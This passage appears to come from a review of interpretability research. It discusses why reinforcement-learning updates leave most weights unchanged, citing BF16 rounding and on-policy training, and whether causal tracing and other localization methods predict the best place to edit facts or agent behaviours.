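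Behaviour also depends on the weights that an update leaves unchanged. An agent might already be able to find its way to a key or a door, using hundreds of neurons for each, but normally go to the key. Changing a single weight might make it go to the door instead. That behaviour would still depend on all the neurons used to find the door, and ablating any of them could disrupt it. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a sparse update doesn't make the resulting model sparse.

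Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can't record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent looked unchanged after rounding. A weight of 0.1 has to move by about 0.0004 before its stored value changes. A typical step in this training is about 0.000003, so that would take about 130 steps in the same direction.

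Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise traces the sparsity in a 30-billion-parameter model to the conversion to BF16. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that more weights change as reinforcement learning continues.

Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning when rounding is taken into account. Using a count designed for BF16, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Reward may not be the cause, though. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would produce anyway. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) supports this explanation, because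 it found small, sparse changes in models trained to imitate a teacher on text the models themselves had generated. Miahi and Belilovsky suggest another cause, the small steps that reinforcement learning needs to remain stable.

Which weights change may not matter either. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), each of 20 training runs could change only a random 1 per cent of a model's weights. Nearly all of them matched or beat training the whole model, although any two runs shared almost no trainable weights. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that the weights changed in separate runs overlapped by about 60 per cent, when chance would predict 37. These results can both be true if training tends to change certain weights but works equally well when restricted to others.

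### Finding a fact and editing it

Research on factual knowledge suggests that engineers often can't use localisation to find where to change a model, though it would be especially useful if they could. In causal tracing, one way to locate a fact, the experimenter adds noise to the words that name the fact's subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activity one layer at a time. The experimenter infers that the layer where this best recovers the answer is important for recalling the fact.

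*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, found that the layers identified by tracing were not the best ones to edit to change the model's answer. The tracing results explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. A likely reason is that tracing detects where information normally passes, whereas an edit only has to override it somewhere before the model produces its answer.

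A successful edit also doesn't establish where a behaviour is located, because the behaviour may be just as easy to change from other places. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which successful edits seemed to confirm a behaviour's location, but the evidence disappeared when the comparison used the best possible edit instead of a convenient one.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) addresses the objection that tracing finds the wrong place. Its experiments inserted invented facts into known parts of a 7-billion-parameter model, either its main weights or a small set of added weights called a LoRA. A locating method identified the right part in 17 of 18 pairs, but even this accuracy did not help predict which intervention would best make the model forget the facts. Intervening on the LoRA worked better in 35 of 36 cases, and the better place to intervene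 matched the place of storage in only 17.

The problem also arises in agents built on language models. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used records of people correcting such agents to locate the computations behind their failures, then compared localised edits with training the agents to imitate the corrections. Across five families of models, none of the measurements it tested that took little compute could predict which approach would work better. The better approach could differ even between training runs of the same model.
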